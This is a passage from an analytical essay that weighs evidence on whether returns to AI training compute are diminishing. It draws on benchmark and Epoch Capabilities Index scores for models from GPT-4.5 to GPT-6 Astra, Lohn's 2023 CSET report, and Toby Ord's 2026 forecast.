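| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10x | 11.4 | 11.4 |

The gain per tenfold increase in compute was almost the same, so the employees could have been right that the improvement was far smaller even though returns to compute hadn't fallen.

The close match is partly luck. InstructGPT's score could be from 80 to 112, so the first gain could be from 8 to 25 points per tenfold increase in compute. Better algorithms also contributed to both gains. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, the gains were about 7 and 6 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. The scores therefore don't rule out a modest decline, but they give no sign that the gains abruptly stopped.

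### GPT-4.5

The public reaction to GPT-4.5 was much like the employees' reaction to Orion. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* recounts that OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and that GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

According to the essay, much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from the models OpenAI had released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. People compared GPT-4.5 with the latest GPT-4o and with reasoning models, not with the GPT-4 of March 2023. To isolate the effect of pre-training, the essay uses a trend between compute and benchmark scores, fitted to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months. GPT-4.5's actual scores were at or above those the trend predicted from its estimated compute.

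The ECI gives a similar result. If we start from the score of the largest Llama 3.1 model and add 7 to 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, we would expect GPT-4.5 to score 134 or 135. It scores 137.6, with a 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4.

This is good evidence against a collapse in returns, but it breaks the rule of comparing models only within one family. OpenAI may have had better data and training methods than Meta, which could have hidden a weaker return to compute. One reader of the essay also pointed out that post-training had become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the tests, so the return to compute is hard to judge without access to the models before post-training.

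The commercial disappointment was better justified. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, lists GPT-4.5's prices as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. A tenfold increase in pre-training can bring the expected gain and still be a poor purchase if other methods achieve as much for less money.

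### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If OpenAI had kept multiplying training compute by 100 with each generation, GPT-5 would have needed over 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. To many people, this seemed to confirm that scaling was over.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of money. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the pre-training cost for the same performance falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies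 by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Transformer concludes that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments.

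We therefore can't use GPT-5 to measure the return to training compute. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 using less training compute, so the third step of the method would give an implausible negative return. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so some of the gain came from extra inference. The release showed that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models than a larger pre-training run, but it didn't show that a larger run would have failed.

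Epoch AI predicted that the cheap gains from scaling post-training would soon run out. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and could continue for little more than a year before post-training made up much of the total training cost. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

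### A diagnosis from 2023

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that sharply diminishing returns were slowing the growth of the largest models. Enough time has passed to check this claim.

Lohn took OpenAI's published results on 23 programming problems for models trained like GPT-4 and converted them into dollar costs and pass rates. A $10 million model solved the problems 64% of the time, and a $100 million model 74%. The extrapolated pass rates are about 80% for a $1 billion model and 91% for a $1 trillion model.

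The comparison isolates compute well, but the measure has a ceiling. The share of failures falls from 36% to 26%, 20% and finally 9%. Each tenfold increase in spending removes about a quarter of the remaining failures. The gains in percentage points shrink mainly because fewer failures remain, so the figures are weak evidence that compute itself becomes less effective.

Lohn also argued that training compute was growing more slowly. A trend line with a bend fitted the compute of record-setting models much better than a straight one, and the gaps between GPT releases had roughly doubled each time, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have arrived in September 2028. It arrived 877 days after GPT-4, though it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4's compute implies growth of about 4x a year since GPT-4, so developers kept making their largest training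 runs much larger.

Lohn was largely right, however, about the best-performing models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3x its compute. Lohn had also foreseen one of the reasons. Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained with 100x more compute costs about 10x as much to run, which gives developers a strong incentive to make smaller models perform well enough instead.

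Lohn's argument was weaker when he inferred users' preferences from downloads. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the smallest version of Llama had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. But the most capable models weren't available there, as Lohn noted, so the figures left out the users who most needed those models.

Lohn's most useful observation was that better methods could achieve more than extra spending on compute. At the time of the report, a system built on GPT-4 already held the record on the full set of programming problems, at 94.4%. On his trend, matching that score through scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Other methods soon more than made up for the slower growth in compute, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the report in 2023 that AI progress was about to slow.

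### Why steady progress isn't evidence of steady returns

Frontier models have improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A newer fit gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. The latest models are still on that trend. When fitted to models released up to June 2026, the trend predicted a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

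The yearly gain in the index can be written as

yearly gain = b × log₁₀(g) + a

Here b is the gain per tenfold increase in training compute, g is the yearly growth in that compute, and a is the yearly contribution of everything else. Suppose compute grows 5x a year. A yearly gain of 14 points could come from b = 12 and a = 5.6. If returns to compute then halved, so that b = 6, and other improvements rose to 9.8 points a year, the total would still be 14 and the chart would still show a straight line.

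Something like this probably happened after GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 used less than 3x GPT-4's compute but scores 21 points higher. If training compute had caused all of that gain, each tenfold increase would have to add at least 44 points, about five times the slope within the Llama families. Most of the improvement must have come from other sources, mainly reasoning and the methods used to train it. Estimates that assume 5x growth a year therefore attribute too much of this period's progress to compute.

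Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test for a change of pace without choosing a curve to suit the conclusion. The researchers repeatedly fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the change best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

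The fourth measure, an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in training. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated. It is also unclear from the study how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers, because the two arrived within a few months of each other.

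METR's time horizon is one of the three measures that accelerated. METR's January 2026 figures show it doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. But METR's test tasks are now too short for the best models. METR estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the published values level off, the cause may be a lack of long tasks.

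Single tests are even less informative about returns because they saturate so quickly, as Ho and colleagues found. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The next model can gain almost nothing on it, however much better that model is. As with earlier tests, lower loss from extra compute can't explain such a fast rise in scores.

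### Ord's forecast and the opposing ones

In the discussion thread by Tremlett and Ord, Toby Ord predicted in February 2026 that compute scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. He expects a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. Scaling would still matter, but it would no longer mainly determine the pace of progress or which company leads.

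He thought progress would keep its pace in 2026 because some cheap gains remained. Developers could increase RL about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and he thought they had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. A large batch of new chips was also due. After 2026, he expects pre-training, RL and inference all to become too expensive to scale at the old rate. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will hold, and he allows that a new way to use compute could restart the process.

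Progress in 2026 is consistent with this forecast but doesn't favour it over competing forecasts. The best ECI score rose about 12 points in under nine months, from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, which is about 16 points a year. Shorter periods can be very misleading. The best score rose by less than one point from late April to the end of August, then by more than four in a day with Astra.

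We can roughly translate Ord's forecast into index points, although he says he doesn't mean that the speed at any particular moment will halve. Compute accounts for 41% of the recent gain if algorithms improve 10x a year, or 59% if they improve 3x a year. Halving its contribution would therefore cut the yearly gain from 14 points to 10 or 11, leaving the best score only 3 or 4 points below the trend after one year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new frontier model at the start of 2027 is 10 points wide, from 166 to 176, so it would probably take two years or more to distinguish Ord's slowdown from ordinary variation.

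He also explains why a slowdown might not show up in the index. RL works best on tasks that have checkable answers and that companies care enough about to train on, and benchmarks tend to contain the same tasks. Benchmark scores may therefore keep rising while models improve more slowly at everything else. METR's measure takes little account of cost, so its results could also keep improving because developers spend more on each attempt. These concerns are reasonable, but they make the forecast harder to refute. A fair test would need a measure of less checkable work, chosen before 2027.

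Others expect compute scaling to matter more again. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thinks this will happen to pre-training once the easy gains from reasoning run out. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes the same prediction for economic reasons. Serving customers with varied needs would require RL on a great many subjects, and models that write long chains of reasoning are expensive to run. Eventually it becomes cheaper to train a larger model that needs fewer tokens. Josh You told Transformer that he didn't expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027, so the results of such runs may arrive in the same years as the slowdown Ord expects.

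Ord also expects developers to return to pre-training for whatever gains it still offers, but the two sides disagree about how large those gains will be. A 1e27 FLOP run, with five times GPT-4.5's pre-training compute, would test this. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, it should add about 6 points if the methods stay the same. A gain of 1 or 2 points would support Ord.

AI progress could also slow for reasons other than diminishing returns. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that longer construction times would slow compute growth and therefore AI progress. If progress slowed while spending on compute was still growing 3x to 4x a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, slower compute growth would be a less convincing explanation.

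### The numbers that would settle it

Outsiders mainly lack training compute figures for the closed models released in 2026. Benchmark scores for these models are plentiful, but according to a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate the gain from each tenfold increase in compute at the frontier.

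OpenAI could provide a good test of diminishing returns by disclosing how much compute it used to train each of GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. It released all three on the same day in July 2026, and Epoch AI scores them at 156.2, 158.9 and 161.1. Suppose they share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. If Sol took 3x as much as Luna, the gain is about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, similar to the Llama slope. If it took 10x as much, the gain is only about 5, which would suggest that returns have fallen. But if OpenAI trained the smaller models on the outputs of the largest, the comparison would be weak evidence, because the smaller ones would have benefited from compute that isn't counted in their totals.

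Any published compute figure depends on what it counts. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. A useful disclosure would therefore list compute for pre-training, RL and synthetic data separately, and give scores before and after RL at a fixed number of tokens per answer. The most useful addition would be results from a few smaller models trained with the same methods. Developers probably have most of these numbers already, since they use small runs to plan large ones.
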